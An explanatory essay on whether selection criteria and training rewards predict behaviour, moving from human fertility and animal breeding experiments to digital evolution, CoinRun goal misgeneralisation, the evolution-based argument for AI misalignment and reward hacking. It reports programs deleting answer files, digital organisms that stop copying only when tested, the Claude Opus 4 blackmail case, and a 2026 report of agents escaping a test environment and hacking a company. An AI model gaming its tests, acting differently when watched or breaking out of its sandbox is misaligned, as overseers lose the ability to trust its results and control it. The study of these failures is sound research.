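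Cannell and one of these critics, who writes as TekhneMakre, continued the argument in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023). Cannell pointed out that many individuals in every species leave no offspring, and that selection depends on such failures. Whether an animal dies young or decides not to breed makes no difference to selection. TekhneMakre replied that the distinction matters a great deal for understanding what the animal is trying to do. Few men are eager to donate sperm, although it could give them many children they would not have to raise. Many couples who could easily raise a child take care not to conceive one.

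Cannell gave examples of people who do seem to pursue descendants, including men who go to great lengths to donate sperm as often as possible. He also argued that a brain running on only about 20 watts cannot calculate how each action will affect future generations, so its best design would rely on simpler goals. This is much like the economists' explanation for why we enjoy food. It is a good reason for people to have other desires, but it doesn't explain why they use contraception or turn down opportunities that would obviously give them more children.

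The size of the population is also a poor guide to what people are trying to do. It rose from about one billion in 1800 to over eight billion today, while women in one country after another began to have fewer children. Better food, sanitation and medicine kept more people alive, and people wanted these things for many reasons. Cannell's figures refute the claim that human desires have been disastrous for human genes so far, but they do not show that people use their opportunities to reproduce, or that assuming they do would let someone predict the size of their families.

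TekhneMakre eventually withdrew the claim that people are "misaligned" with evolution, because evolution has no plans that people could defeat. TekhneMakre still held the more modest claim that a process can select strongly for one thing and produce a creature that pursues another. Cannell did not accept that this made humanity a failure in any sense that matters.

### Will selection bring back large families?

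If some people have more children because of traits they pass on, those people should become more common. In 2019 Jason Collins and Lionel Page used this argument to criticise the United Nations' population forecasts, which assumed that fertility in countries with small families would settle around a long-term average. They replaced that assumption with a model in which children partly inherit their parents' tendency to have large or small families. In their model, fertility rises again and the world's population grows larger than the United Nations expected.

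In an invented group, ten women have 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3 and 4 children, an average of 1.7. Their 17 children grew up in families with an average of 2.53 children, because four of them came from the largest family and none came from the childless women. If the next generation inherits a fifth of the 0.83 difference between these averages, it will average 1.7 + 0.17 = 1.87 children. If nothing else changes, the average passes 2.1 in the third generation.

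But much else usually does change. South Korea's fertility rate fell from about 6 in 1960 to 0.75 in 2024, or by about two children per 25-year generation. This fall was about 12 times as fast as the rise that selection produces in the example. Any inherited tendency among South Koreans to have large families had little effect compared with changes in work, housing, education and marriage. Fertility has also continued to fall in many rich countries since Collins and Page published their forecast, although a few years is too short to test a process that takes generations.

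Colleran's survey includes models in which low fertility persists because new ways of life appear faster than selection can act against them. Suppose people who dislike city life have more children today. Their descendants become more common, but by then a new form of entertainment or work may discourage births among them too. A gene that increases family size in one generation may have no effect two generations later, so researchers cannot assume the heritability they measure today will last.

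Culture raises a similar problem. Some religious communities have large families and could in principle make up an ever larger share of the population, but their children may leave or adopt their neighbours' habits. One commenter on Cannell's essay argued that such a community can be immune to outside influence only if it isolates its members more than the wider society would tolerate. The Hutterites and the Amish have kept many of their children, so heavy losses are not inevitable, but forecasters have to estimate how many children will leave as well as how many will be born.

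These objections cast more doubt on the size and timing of the rebound than on the reasoning behind it. As long as heritable differences in family size persist, selection will favour larger families, and fertility will stay low only if some other influence keeps pushing it down. Nobody knows whether that influence will last another century.

The forecast also applies to populations and is of little use for predicting what individuals will do. Someone could correctly predict that Swedish women will average 2.1 children in 2100 without being able to predict whether a particular couple will have any. In the ten invented families, if a fifth of the difference is inherited, someone from the family with four children is expected to have less than half a child more than someone from a family with two. Income, health and whether that person meets a suitable partner could easily matter more.

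A rise in fertility would not show what people had come to want, because selection could favour any trait that leads to more births, such as a stronger desire for babies, a preference for marrying young or a habit of forgetting to take the pill. If forgetfulness were the main cause, a contraceptive implant that worked for years without the user having to remember it could stop the rise. The implant would have much less effect on people who wanted larger families.

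## What happens when experimenters choose the selection criterion?

In a laboratory or on a computer, researchers can choose the selection criterion in advance, whereas with wild animals and people they have to work out what selection favoured in the past. When researchers choose the criterion, they know exactly what it is, so a failed prediction cannot be due to a mistake about it.

### Beetles chosen by the size of their population

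In the 1970s the biologist Michael Wade divided flour beetles into many small populations, each founded by 16 adults. Every 37 days he counted the adults in each population, then used the largest populations to found the next set in one treatment and the smallest in another. He never selected individual beetles. After nine rounds, according to *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor*, the populations selected for large size averaged 178 beetles and those selected for small size 20.

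Anyone who knew Wade's rule could have predicted which treatment would end up with more beetles, but would have found it much harder to predict how a population would stay small. When Wade tested the beetles, the treatments differed in egg-laying, as one might expect, but also in body weight, in how fast the young developed and in cannibalism. He thought that all of these had contributed. Flour beetles eat the eggs and pupae of their own species. Eating an egg lowers the number of adults as much as not laying it, so choosing the smallest populations can favour both cannibalism and laying fewer eggs.

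Wade also kept populations without selecting among them. Over the same nine rounds they shrank from more than 200 adults to about 50, which he attributed to selection among the individuals within each population. A beetle that eats its neighbours' eggs gets a meal and leaves its own young with fewer competitors, even if the population suffers. When Wade selected for large populations, the two kinds of selection therefore seem to have had opposite effects on population size. His selection left these populations over three times as large as the unselected ones, but at 178 adults they were still smaller than at the start, so a prediction that they would grow would have been wrong.

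### Hens chosen by the cage

Egg farmers have a similar problem, because hens that share a cage peck one another, sometimes to death. Suppose an aggressive hen lays 10 more eggs a year than she otherwise would, but causes each of her eight cage mates to lay 5 fewer. A farmer who scores hens individually will breed from her, but one who scores whole cages will not, because her cage lays 30 fewer eggs in total.

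Muir, in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, describes a line of White Leghorns that he began selecting by the cage in 1982. He housed the daughters of each cockerel together and kept or rejected the whole family according to how the group performed. The results changed quickly:

| | Generation 2 | Generation 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in a year | 68% | 8.8% |
| Average days survived | 169 | 348 |
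| Eggs per hen per day | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Eggs per hen housed | 91 | 237 |

By the sixth generation, hens in shared cages died no more often than unselected hens that lived alone (9.1%). Most of the improvement in survival had come by the third generation. Longer lives account for most of the extra eggs. At the original rate of 0.52 eggs a day, a hen that survived 348 days would lay 181 eggs, an increase of 90 out of the total increase of 146. Muir could reasonably have expected more eggs per cage, and also fewer deaths, because a cage with fewer deaths produces more eggs. He could not have predicted from the criterion alone how much of the gain would come from survival and how much from faster laying.

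Muir compared his hens with an unselected line, so his experiment doesn't show what would have happened if he had bred from the best individual layers. *Shifting the Level of Selection in Science* argues that breeding this way can lower total production, because the most productive hens in a coop also do the most harm to the others. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects* reports a similar pattern in *Arabidopsis*, a small relative of mustard. When Charles Goodnight selected for leaf area, the plants responded if he chose whole groups but not if he chose individuals. A likely reason is that some plants grew large leaves partly by limiting their neighbours' growth.

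Craig and Muir (1996), in a companion paper also called *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, tested whether Muir's chickens had become gentler after seven generations. In cages of twelve, the selected hens fought less than hens of the unselected line they came from, and both fought less than a commercial strain. But in staged contests between pairs of birds, the selected hens were no less aggressive than the unselected ones, and the selected males were *more* aggressive and tended to dominate males of the other line. Muir had scored families by how hens fared in shared cages, so a male's behaviour towards a strange male had never counted. Anyone who predicted the males' behaviour from how their sisters behaved in cages would have been wrong.

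Other experiments of this kind also tend to produce what the experimenter selects for. Marín, Clark and colleagues write in *Abundant empirical evidence of multilevel selection revealed by a bibliometric review* that several dozen laboratory studies have imposed selection on groups and always found a rapid response. They also expect that some studies with negative results went unpublished, so "always" is probably too strong. They find no general rule about whether selection on groups and selection on individuals will act in the same direction or in opposite ones, and recommend studying each case separately.

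### Creatures that fell over

In digital evolution, the experimenter writes a fitness function as code, and the program repeatedly copies the highest-scoring designs with random changes.

In the early 1990s Karl Sims used this method to evolve creatures made of jointed blocks in a simulated world with gravity and friction. He wanted them to walk or crawl, so he scored each one by its average speed over the ground during its ten-second life. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) reports that the creatures instead became tall and rigid and fell over, some turning a somersault at the end to travel a little further.

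A tall creature could score well just by falling over. When a pole 20 metres tall topples without its foot slipping, its midpoint moves 10 metres sideways. Over ten seconds, that averages one metre per second without legs or coordination. A pole twice as tall scores twice as much, so selection could improve the score by adding height alone. Sims fixed the problem by giving each creature time to collapse before he started measuring.

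Peter Krcah later tried to evolve jumping and had to change his fitness function for a similar reason. He first scored creatures by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Most runs produced small creatures that jumped about 7 centimetres, but some produced tall towers that stood still. He then scored the height reached by whichever block had started out lowest, which a motionless tower could not raise. Some of the new creatures scored nearly ten times better than before. They had a heavy head on a long thin pole, and as the head fell, the foot swung up.

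A high score was predictable in both cases, because the program kept whatever scored highest. To predict how the creatures would move, Sims would have needed to compare falling with walking, which is easy once someone has thought of falling. Parker could list the dung fly's options because they were all lengths of time, but nobody could do the same for every body that jointed blocks might form. Lehman and colleagues warn that an outcome that surprised an experienced researcher can look obvious to anyone who reads about it afterwards.

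### Programs that passed their tests

GenProg repairs faulty software by evolving changes to the code. Its fitness function counts how many tests the altered program passes. In one trial, researchers gave it a program that sometimes failed to sort numbers correctly, together with tests that checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because it contained no numbers in the wrong order.

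In another experiment, the fitness function compared each program's output with correct answers stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly received perfect scores, although they were plainly still broken. One program had deleted the answer files, and the scoring code gave full marks whenever the files were missing, so the other programs received perfect scores too.

The researchers intended to select for correct programs, but the selection criterion was the number the scoring code returned. For most programs a human programmer would write, a high score meant the program was correct, so the tests had seemed adequate. GenProg often repairs programs successfully, and Lehman and colleagues report that better tests or restrictions on what programs could do eventually produced working repairs in these cases too.

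### Organisms that stopped copying themselves

Charles Ofria's organisms were programs that copied themselves, and the faster copiers became more common. Organisms that performed certain tasks could run their code faster, which also sped up their copying. Ofria wanted to isolate how organisms come to withstand harmful mutations, so he tried to stop their copying rate from improving. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured how fast the mutant copied itself in a separate test environment, and deleted it if it was faster than its parent.

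Copying rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise again. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, while the inputs in the main environment varied. Some organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received the test inputs, so they passed the test and went on copying quickly in the main environment.

Ofria then gave the test the same random mixture of inputs as the main environment, so that organisms could not tell the two apart. This slowed the rise but did not stop it. Some organisms now performed the useful tasks only some of the time, apparently at random. An organism that did a task half the time had a 50% chance of not doing it during the test. If it passed, the system would not test it again until its next mutation, and meanwhile it and its copies benefited from the task. Ofria finally succeeded by tracking how fast each lineage copied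 itself in the main environment and deleting any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

The system removed mutants that copied quickly when given the test's inputs and favoured those that copied quickly when given any others. A mutation that made an organism copy slowly in the test and quickly elsewhere could therefore spread, without the organism needing any notion of being tested. Ofria could have predicted that the surviving mutants would copy slowly in the test, but he was wrong to expect them to do the same outside it.

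### How often does this happen?

Lehman and colleagues used mailing lists to ask digital evolution researchers for stories, received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes, which they call a "greatest hits" collection. A researcher whose simulated creature learned to walk as expected had no reason to reply. Nobody knows how many runs the 90 submissions were drawn from, so the collection cannot show whether surprises occur in one run in three or one in a thousand. Lehman and colleagues think the most common kind of surprise in their field is probably a gap between what researchers meant to select and what they did select. That is an informed opinion about which kind is most common, and it does not give the share of runs that produce a surprise.

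The problem has outlasted the early experiments. In February 2025 the company Sakana AI presented a system that used language models and evolutionary search to write faster code for graphics processors. Some of its most impressive results turned out to depend on a flaw in how the evaluation handled memory, which let programs avoid the check on whether their answers were correct. Sakana acknowledged this after outside users found that some of the code did not perform as reported. (Language models trained by reinforcement learning also exploit faulty tests.)

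### An agent that ran past the coin

In all the computer examples so far, the system scored well in a way its designers did not want. A system can also do what its designers want throughout training and then stop doing it when conditions change, even if the designers scored exactly the right thing.

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple video game for measuring how well agents handle levels they did not see in training. The agent controls a character that starts at the far left of a level, with a single coin at the far right and fixed and moving obstacles in between. Hitting an obstacle kills the character. The agent receives a reward only for collecting the coin. A computer generates the levels, so memorising one route does not help.

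Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on video game levels where a coin always lay beside the wall at the right-hand end. The agents learned to reach the coin reliably. The team then put the coin in random reachable places. The agents still avoided obstacles and reached the end of the level, but they generally ignored the coin.

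*CoinRun* (2023) reports a later version of the experiment, in which an agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. When it missed the coin, it did not turn back. An agent running to the right will often bump into a coin on its way, and a baseline agent, included to show how often this happens, got the coin in 55.50% of levels. The difference of 3.63 percentage points could be due to the trained agent's greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

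During training, an agent that ran to the right would have earned the same reward as one that sought the coin, so the reward could not favour either. In the same way, selection could not separate the imaginary creatures that misjudged meals differently but ate the same ones. Langosco and colleagues call it goal misgeneralisation when an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but appears to use them for something other than what its training rewarded.

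They also propose a way to distinguish this from simple incompetence. It compares how likely the agent's path would be if the agent were pursuing some goal with how likely it would be if the agent were following arbitrary rules. In a small grid world, they moved the goal and examined an agent that reliably went to the goal's old location. They calculated a 0.9999 probability that this agent was pursuing a goal, compared with 0.07 for an agent that got stuck when its starting point changed. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so for CoinRun they had to rely on further experiments.

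One of these tested whether the agent was heading right or heading for the wall, which had also been next to the coin in every training level. The team made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and ran straight through every time, so "move right" is the better description. The training method also used a second component, the critic, which estimates how much reward will follow from each position and guides the training of the component that chooses the moves. The critic gave its highest ratings to positions just in front of the wall, and the presence of a visible coin made no discernible difference to its ratings. So the same rewards on the same levels led the two components to respond to different things, neither of which was the coin.

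### Moving the coin during training

When the team placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, agents missed it far less often in the test, and more randomisation helped further. In those levels, an agent that ran past the coin lost the reward, so training could now favour seeking the coin over running right. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins scattered over the rightmost fifth of each training level, and the agents learned to find coins anywhere.

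Slightly varying a goal's location during training does not always stop agents from relying on that location. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find a piece of cheese in a maze. When the cheese was always in the top right corner during training, the agents went to that corner even after the team moved the cheese. When the team scattered the cheese over a region around the corner during training, the agents still relied partly on location until the region was quite large. Designers of a new maze would therefore have to test how much variation it needs.

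In another maze task, agents earned a reward for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good policy. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless, but the agents still went out of their way to collect them all before opening the last chest.

Langosco and colleagues chose each of these changes because it separated the reward from something that had accompanied it in training. Like the collected anecdotes, the experiments show that such failures happen, but not how often they happen when nobody arranges them. They do suggest that one could predict such failures by listing everything that accompanied the reward in training and asking which of those things will later be absent or in a different place. For CoinRun, the list would have included the right-hand end and the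 wall.

The list does not show which item the agent will follow. In a final variation, the team rewarded agents for reaching a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze, then offered them a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agents had learned equally well that the target was yellow and that it was a line. They went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding mazes where the red line blocked the way to it. The training reward gave no reason to expect colour to matter more than shape.

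## Does human evolution show that a trained AI will not want what it was trained for?

The agents that ran past the coin were small programs in a simple video game. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), expect AI systems far more capable than people to go wrong in a similar way and kill everyone. One of their main reasons is that something similar happened in human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left descendants, but it produced people who use contraception.

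Yudkowsky makes this argument in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), and Soares makes a version of it in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and its online supplement develop it further. They compare natural selection with gradient descent, the method developers use to train most current AI models. A model contains a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, and a loss function scores how badly the model does on its training examples. The training program calculates which small change to each weight would lower the loss, makes those changes and repeats. Developers choose the loss function, but nobody writes down what the model should want.

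The argument has four premises:

1. Natural selection optimised our ancestors for a single thing, inclusive fitness.
2. The people it produced do not pursue inclusive fitness. They pursue things that used to lead to it, such as tasty food and sex.
3. The difference mattered little until people became very capable, and then it quickly mattered a great deal.
4. Gradient descent resembles natural selection in the relevant way, because both keep whatever scores well, however it works inside.

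The weak conclusion is that a trained system's goals *can* differ from its training objective. One example is enough to show that something can happen, and most critics accept this conclusion. Even *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, a post from January 2026, does not object to it. But to predict a disaster, Yudkowsky and Soares need the strong conclusion, that the goals *will* differ drastically once the system is capable enough.

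### Why skills might carry over when goals do not

Soares imagines a company that trains an AI in many simulated worlds. The AI learns to follow instructions, to let certain characters remove it from a game, and to answer moral questions well. The company concludes that alignment, or getting an AI to pursue what its developers intend, was easy. Then the AI becomes good at physics, engineering and psychology, far beyond anything it met in training. Soares predicts a "sharp left turn", in which the AI's skills carry over to the new situations but its willingness to let people shut it down does not.

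His reason is that the world corrects false beliefs but not goals. An AI that is wrong about how strong steel is will build bridges that fall down, so training pushes it towards the truth, and the methods of reasoning it acquires also work on new problems. Training does not correct a goal that leads to the right behaviour in every training example. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives the example of an AI trained to paint a barn red. It might come to like smooth arm movements, bright colours or approving looks from its owner, and any of these would get the barn painted.

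This reasoning doesn't depend on human evolution, and the coin experiment supports it. But it shows only that many goals fit the same training, which is a reason for uncertainty, not yet a reason to expect a drastic difference. Developers can also add examples that separate the possible goals, as researchers did in the coin experiment by moving the coin in 2% of levels. Yudkowsky answers that they cannot do this for the most important cases, because nobody can let a dangerous AI overpower its operators, mark that as a mistake and train it again. Its good behaviour would have to carry over from safe situations to dangerous ones, and human history is meant to be evidence of how likely that is.

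### Was fitness ever the target?

Kaj Sotala, a writer on AI, argued in 2023 that fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait and is not the target of selection. Sotala imagines a breeder who likes pale moths and has 36 pale ones, 48 intermediate and 16 dark. The breeder lets all the pale moths breed, three quarters of the intermediate ones and half of the dark ones. If each breeding moth contributes 100 eggs or sperm, the gene for paleness goes from 120 copies to 5,400, a fitness of 45, and the gene for darkness goes from 80 copies to 2,600, a fitness of 32.5. The two fitness values measure how strongly the breeder favoured each gene, but it would be odd to say that the breeder was trying to produce fit moths rather than pale ones.

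In nature, the trait that selection favours also keeps changing. Soot from English factories gave dark peppered moths better camouflage, and cleaner air later returned the advantage to pale ones. Sotala concludes that we should check whether people still have the particular traits that selection favoured in them, such as enjoying sex and caring for children. Most people do. An AI trained for a single, unchanging trait might keep it even more reliably.

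A commenter replied that English moths became dark *because* dark moths survived better. Survival and reproduction explain both changes of colour, so they are closer to being the target than any colour. Similarly, a program that learns a board game will drop an opening once its opponents learn to beat it, even though the program is always rewarded for winning.

Comparing people with the traits that selection gave them also sets a test that no training process could fail. The coin agents would pass it, because they kept the habit that training had strengthened, which was running to the right. Sotala is right that selection doesn't steadily increase any one quantity, as the prisoner's dilemma showed. But in every generation the variants that reproduced better spread, and people routinely give up chances to reproduce.

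*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* proposes breeding as a closer comparison. Breeders, like AI developers, have a purpose and can change their methods when they dislike the results. Muir's hens are a fair example of what to expect. He bred for productive cages and got them, but the males were also more aggressive towards strangers. This result supports the weak conclusion but gives little support to the strong one.

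### Chromosomes for a dollar

The evidence on family size shows that people don't have as many descendants as they could. The supplement adds an informal online poll about whether they would like to. It asked respondents whether they would pay one dollar to have a million children, each carrying one of the respondent's chromosomes and born to other parents who had agreed to the arrangement. Of more than 1,500 people who answered, about 51% accepted. At $10,000, only 30% did.

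The supplement equates this offer to 21,739 children, dividing a million by the 46 chromosomes in a human cell. But a child inherits only 23 chromosomes from each parent, so the offer is equivalent to about 43,500 children. Yudkowsky and Soares advise against taking the poll seriously, since Yudkowsky's followers are not typical and some may have distrusted the "shady superbeing" who made the offer. The poll counts against the idea that people want genetic success above everything else, but it is poor evidence that they don't care about it at all, because half of the respondents said yes.

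Another page of the supplement, *A lot of people want kids*, imagines a treatment that replaces all the DNA in a person's cells with different molecular machinery and prevents every disease. Yudkowsky and Soares expect parents would be delighted for their children to have it, which would show that people care about children and not about genes. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* objects that selection was never for copies of a particular molecule. If it had been, animals would fill their cells with spare copies of their DNA, which would take very few resources. A heritable trait spreads regardless of which molecule carries it, and most people do want there to be future people who resemble them.

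This is a good answer to the DNA example if the treated children could pass on their parents' traits. It does not explain why so few men want to donate sperm, because a sperm donor passes on both his DNA and his traits.

Sotala also doubts that contraception caused a sudden break with the past. Foragers limited their families too, sometimes by infanticide. In one study of the Ayoreo of Bolivia, 54 of 141 births ended in infanticide. The desire for sex was therefore never enough to produce surviving children, because parents also had to want to raise them. But infanticide in a bad year may have let a forager raise more children in the end, as the !Kung perhaps did by spacing their births. Swedish parents with small families, by contrast, had fewer descendants even after four generations.

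### The genome and the brain

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, objects to the comparison between evolution and training. Selection changes the genome, which specifies how a brain will learn and what it will find rewarding. The brain then learns for decades, and selection cannot correct it during that time. Gradient descent adjusts the model's weights, so it acts directly on what the model has learned.

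Pope therefore denies that people are an example of a system trained in one environment and then used in another. A modern child learns to like ice cream by eating it, whereas an ancestor who never tasted it had a similar brain but different training. In *My objections to “We’re all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, Pope adds that selection could not have penalised a taste for ice cream before ice cream existed. Developers, by contrast, can train out an unwanted taste when they see a model develop it.

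*The Evolution Argument Sucks* goes further. It argues that some possible brains want something as abstract as genetic fitness, but there may be no genome of reasonable size that could reliably produce one, whatever happens to it in childhood. If so, evolution's failure shows that developers can't give an AI a goal just by choosing its architecture and a few training settings, which nobody is trying to do.

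These differences weaken the strong conclusion more than anything Sotala says, but they don't remove the problem entirely. The inherited reward system did move to a new environment, and it now responds to ice cream in a way that selection never tested. Developers can correct only the faults they notice. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, also from the supplement, argues that gradient descent favours whatever most easily produces better behaviour straight away, just as selection gave squirrels an urge to hoard nuts rather than a plan for the winter. It suggests that chatbots learned to flatter users this way, because flattery tended to earn good ratings.

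### Why people became powerful so quickly

Yudkowsky and Soares also use human history to predict that AI abilities will grow suddenly, before anyone can fix the AI's goals. Pope attributes the sudden growth in human abilities to culture. If a brain updates itself twice a second, it makes about 1.26 billion updates over a 20-year generation, while natural selection makes one. In most animals, nearly all of that learning disappears when the individual dies. If people pass on even one part in 10,000 of what they learn, culture accumulates changes more than 100,000 times as fast as selection does.

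AI developers have no comparable waste of learning to eliminate. They already use most of their computing power to train one large model, whereas evolution used its equivalent on billions of brains whose learning was lost when they died. Pope accepts that AI progress could become very fast if AI systems do AI research, and they already do some of it. But that speed-up would have a different cause, so we couldn't predict its outcome from human evolution.

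Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, replies in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* that passing on ideas isn't enough. People also judge which ideas make sense and build on the good ones. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics. An AI that could do this in every field would keep giving itself options that its training never covered. On this account, whether the AI's goals still produce good behaviour among the new options matters more than how abruptly the ability arrives.

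### A designer called Ev

Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is too unlike AI training to teach us much in detail. In the comparison he offers instead, a demigod called Ev designed human beings 100,000 years ago and wanted them to have high inclusive fitness. She could not put that goal directly into their heads, so she gave them a brain that learns and a set of innate rewards, such as pleasure in sweet food and pain from injury. She tested some people in Africa, adjusted the design until they reproduced well, then went away and came back in 2025.

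| In AI development | Evolution analogy | Byrnes's comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Natural selection | Ev |
| Training | Many generations of selection | Learning in one person's lifetime |
| Trained AI | The human species | An adult |
| AI at work | Modern life | 100,000 years without supervision |

Ev meant people's curiosity to make them explore their surroundings, but she would find them playing video games indoors. Some would be taking drugs to suppress the appetite she gave them, or to prevent pregnancy. Byrnes thinks AI developers could be surprised in the same way, even if they had designed every reward themselves, because Ev's surprises came from things people invented later.

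The comparison is closer to AI training because someone chooses the rewards and a learning system responds to them. But Ev is imaginary, so how surprised she would be depends on how much foresight we give her, and a more careful designer might have predicted ice cream. She also left people alone for 100,000 years, whereas developers can watch an AI while it works, which Byrnes considers a major difference. He doubts that testing beforehand would be enough, since an AI that keeps learning will meet situations that no test included.

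Pope and others prefer to drop the designer and compare AI training with what people learn in a lifetime. The brain's reward system then corresponds to the training signal, and a person's values correspond to the AI's goals. This comparison also supports the weak conclusion. Cocaine strongly stimulates the reward system, yet Byrnes does not want to take it, and nor do most people. They care about their friends or their work, not about reward as such. But the comparison makes the strong conclusion look less likely, because most children come to care about at least some of the people who brought them up. However, children start with social instincts that an AI need not have.

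It also suggests that people's values depend heavily on what they experience, and developers have far more control over a model's training data than parents have over a childhood. The optimists add that knowing what you want is easier than knowing how to get it. Someone with no idea how to make a new plague can still be firmly against making one, and an AI could learn that preference long before it had the skill. Byrnes replies that learning the preference early helps only if it is firm enough to last as the AI's ideas and options change.

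### Analogy and direct evidence

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* argues that we no longer need any of these comparisons. In 2005, the evolution analogy may have been among the best evidence available about AI, but researchers can now train models and see what they do in unfamiliar situations. In the same way, the fact that most wars cause fewer than a million casualties is a sensible starting point for forecasting the next war, but it would be absurd to use it to estimate casualties in the Ukraine war, where there is direct evidence. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, also complain that Yudkowsky and Soares's book relies on parables and analogies instead of evidence.

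Yudkowsky and Soares answer that good behaviour in ordinary conditions doesn't distinguish an AI that wants to help from one with stranger motives that usually lead to helping. In *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, they recommend looking at unusual cases, such as one in which the model Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail. Here they are appealing to direct evidence, and experiments of this kind can test the weak conclusion much better than human history can.

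The strong conclusion is harder to test because it concerns AI systems more capable than any studied so far. Soares wrote in 2022 that he would not count a model's good answers to moral questions as evidence against his view. He expected that people had already seen most of the useful warning signs, and admitted that this was inconvenient. He named some things that could change his mind, including a better technical understanding of intelligence. Any forecast about future AI has to extrapolate from something, but extrapolating from today's models seems less risky than extrapolating from apes.

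Some defenders of the argument reply that it doesn't depend on evolution, which is only one illustration of it. A commenter on *The Evolution Argument Sucks* restates it as a general point about optimisation. When a process adjusts a complicated system until it scores well, the score doesn't show how the system achieves it, so nobody can safely infer what the system will do in new conditions. This version avoids most of the objections about genomes and moths, but it justifies only uncertainty about whether a trained AI will want what it was trained for, not the strong conclusion that it won't.

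A related reply is that the argument requires only that a trained system has some goals that can be pursued in many ways, not that evolution had one constant target. Curiosity, compassion and the fear of death are such goals, but blinking is not, because the goal and the behaviour are practically the same. For most of history, these motives led people to nurse the sick or pray for them, and the same motives later led people to eradicate smallpox. An AI with such goals could also start behaving very differently once it discovered new means. Sotala answered that our ancestors would have understood the wish to end a disease and would probably have cheered. New behaviour can be an excellent result if the old motive was good, so the reply about goals explains how an AI's behaviour could change drastically but not why the change should be for the worse.

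### Arguing from one species

Yudkowsky calls humans "the only case we know about". The pessimist in *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue, likewise defends the comparison between evolution and AI training because no other process has searched blindly for whatever scores well and produced a general intelligence.

One case can still shift our opinion. Suppose we think it equally likely that such processes go badly off target 90% or 20% of the time. If the single case we observe went off target, the odds move from even to 4.5 to 1 in favour of the 90% rate, which becomes about 82% likely. This calculation assumes that the human case is a fair sample of a group that includes AI training. If Pope is right about the differences, the odds should move much less.

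Writers on AI also picked humans as their example because our case is so unusual. Most species have shown nothing like a sharp left turn. The choice is reasonable if they want to study general intelligence, but humans are unusual in other ways too, including language, long childhoods and money, and we can't tell from a single case which of these features led to small families. People who lived 10,000 years ago were presumably about as intelligent as we are, but their birth rates were not as low as Sweden's is now. The timing fits an explanation based on schooling, wages and city life at least as well as one based on intelligence. The eight billion people alive today are not independent tests either, because they all inherited much the same reward system from the same ancestors.

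The sample could also mislead in the other direction. A species that lost interest in reproducing as soon as it became intelligent would have died out, so the one intelligent species available for study had to be one that has kept reproducing so far.

### Facts and the word "aligned"

Some of these disagreements are about facts that researchers could discover, including how well a model's goals survive a change of conditions, how much it helps to vary the training examples, whether AI abilities will grow suddenly, and whether people will leave AI systems to work unchecked for long periods. The answers would change how likely the strong conclusion is, whatever one thinks of the comparison with human evolution.

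The dispute over whether humans are "aligned" with evolution is mostly about which standard to use, since both sides accept the same facts about population and birth rates. Cannell, in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, judges by how many copies of human genes exist, while Yudkowsky and Soares judge by how many more copies people could make. In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, one participant adds that fitness in the relevant sense belongs to genes, which can spread even if the people who carry them don't aim to spread them. No further fact about birth rates would settle which standard is right, because evolution had no intentions to compare the result with. For the same reason, Byrnes thinks it is pointless to ask whether "Ev", evolution imagined as a person, would be pleased, since we can invent any wishes we like for her.

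AI developers do have intentions, so the question has a clearer answer for them. A commenter on the January 2026 post thought that humans are far better than chance at producing babies but far worse than the optimum, and would call an AI that did similarly well on its training signal misaligned. Such an AI might satisfy someone who only wanted it to be somewhat useful, but someone planning to give it control of a power grid would have good reason not to.

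## Can an AI model's behaviour be predicted from what its training rewards?

The developers of a language model know how they scored its work during training, but they may not know what it will do afterwards. They first pretrain the model to predict large amounts of text. Later they use reinforcement learning, in which a program or another model grades each attempt at a task and the grade serves as the reward. A coding model might get one point for every test its code passes.

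This arrangement can lead to reward hacking, or scoring well in ways the designers did not intend. For example, a coding model may rewrite the tests instead of fixing the code. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026) reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. Knowing that only correct answers counted makes this behaviour less surprising, but it is harder to predict what the same agents would do when nobody was scoring them.

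### What reward does to a model

In a simple form of reinforcement learning, the training program changes the model's weights after each attempt by

Δ*θ* = *α* (*R* − *b*) ∇ log *π*(*a*)

Here *θ* is the weights, *R* is the reward, *b* is the average reward, and *α* sets the size of the step. *π*(*a*) is the probability the model gave to the action it took, and ∇ log *π*(*a*) is the direction to move the weights to make that action more likely. A reward above the average moves the weights in that direction, and a reward below it moves them the opposite way.

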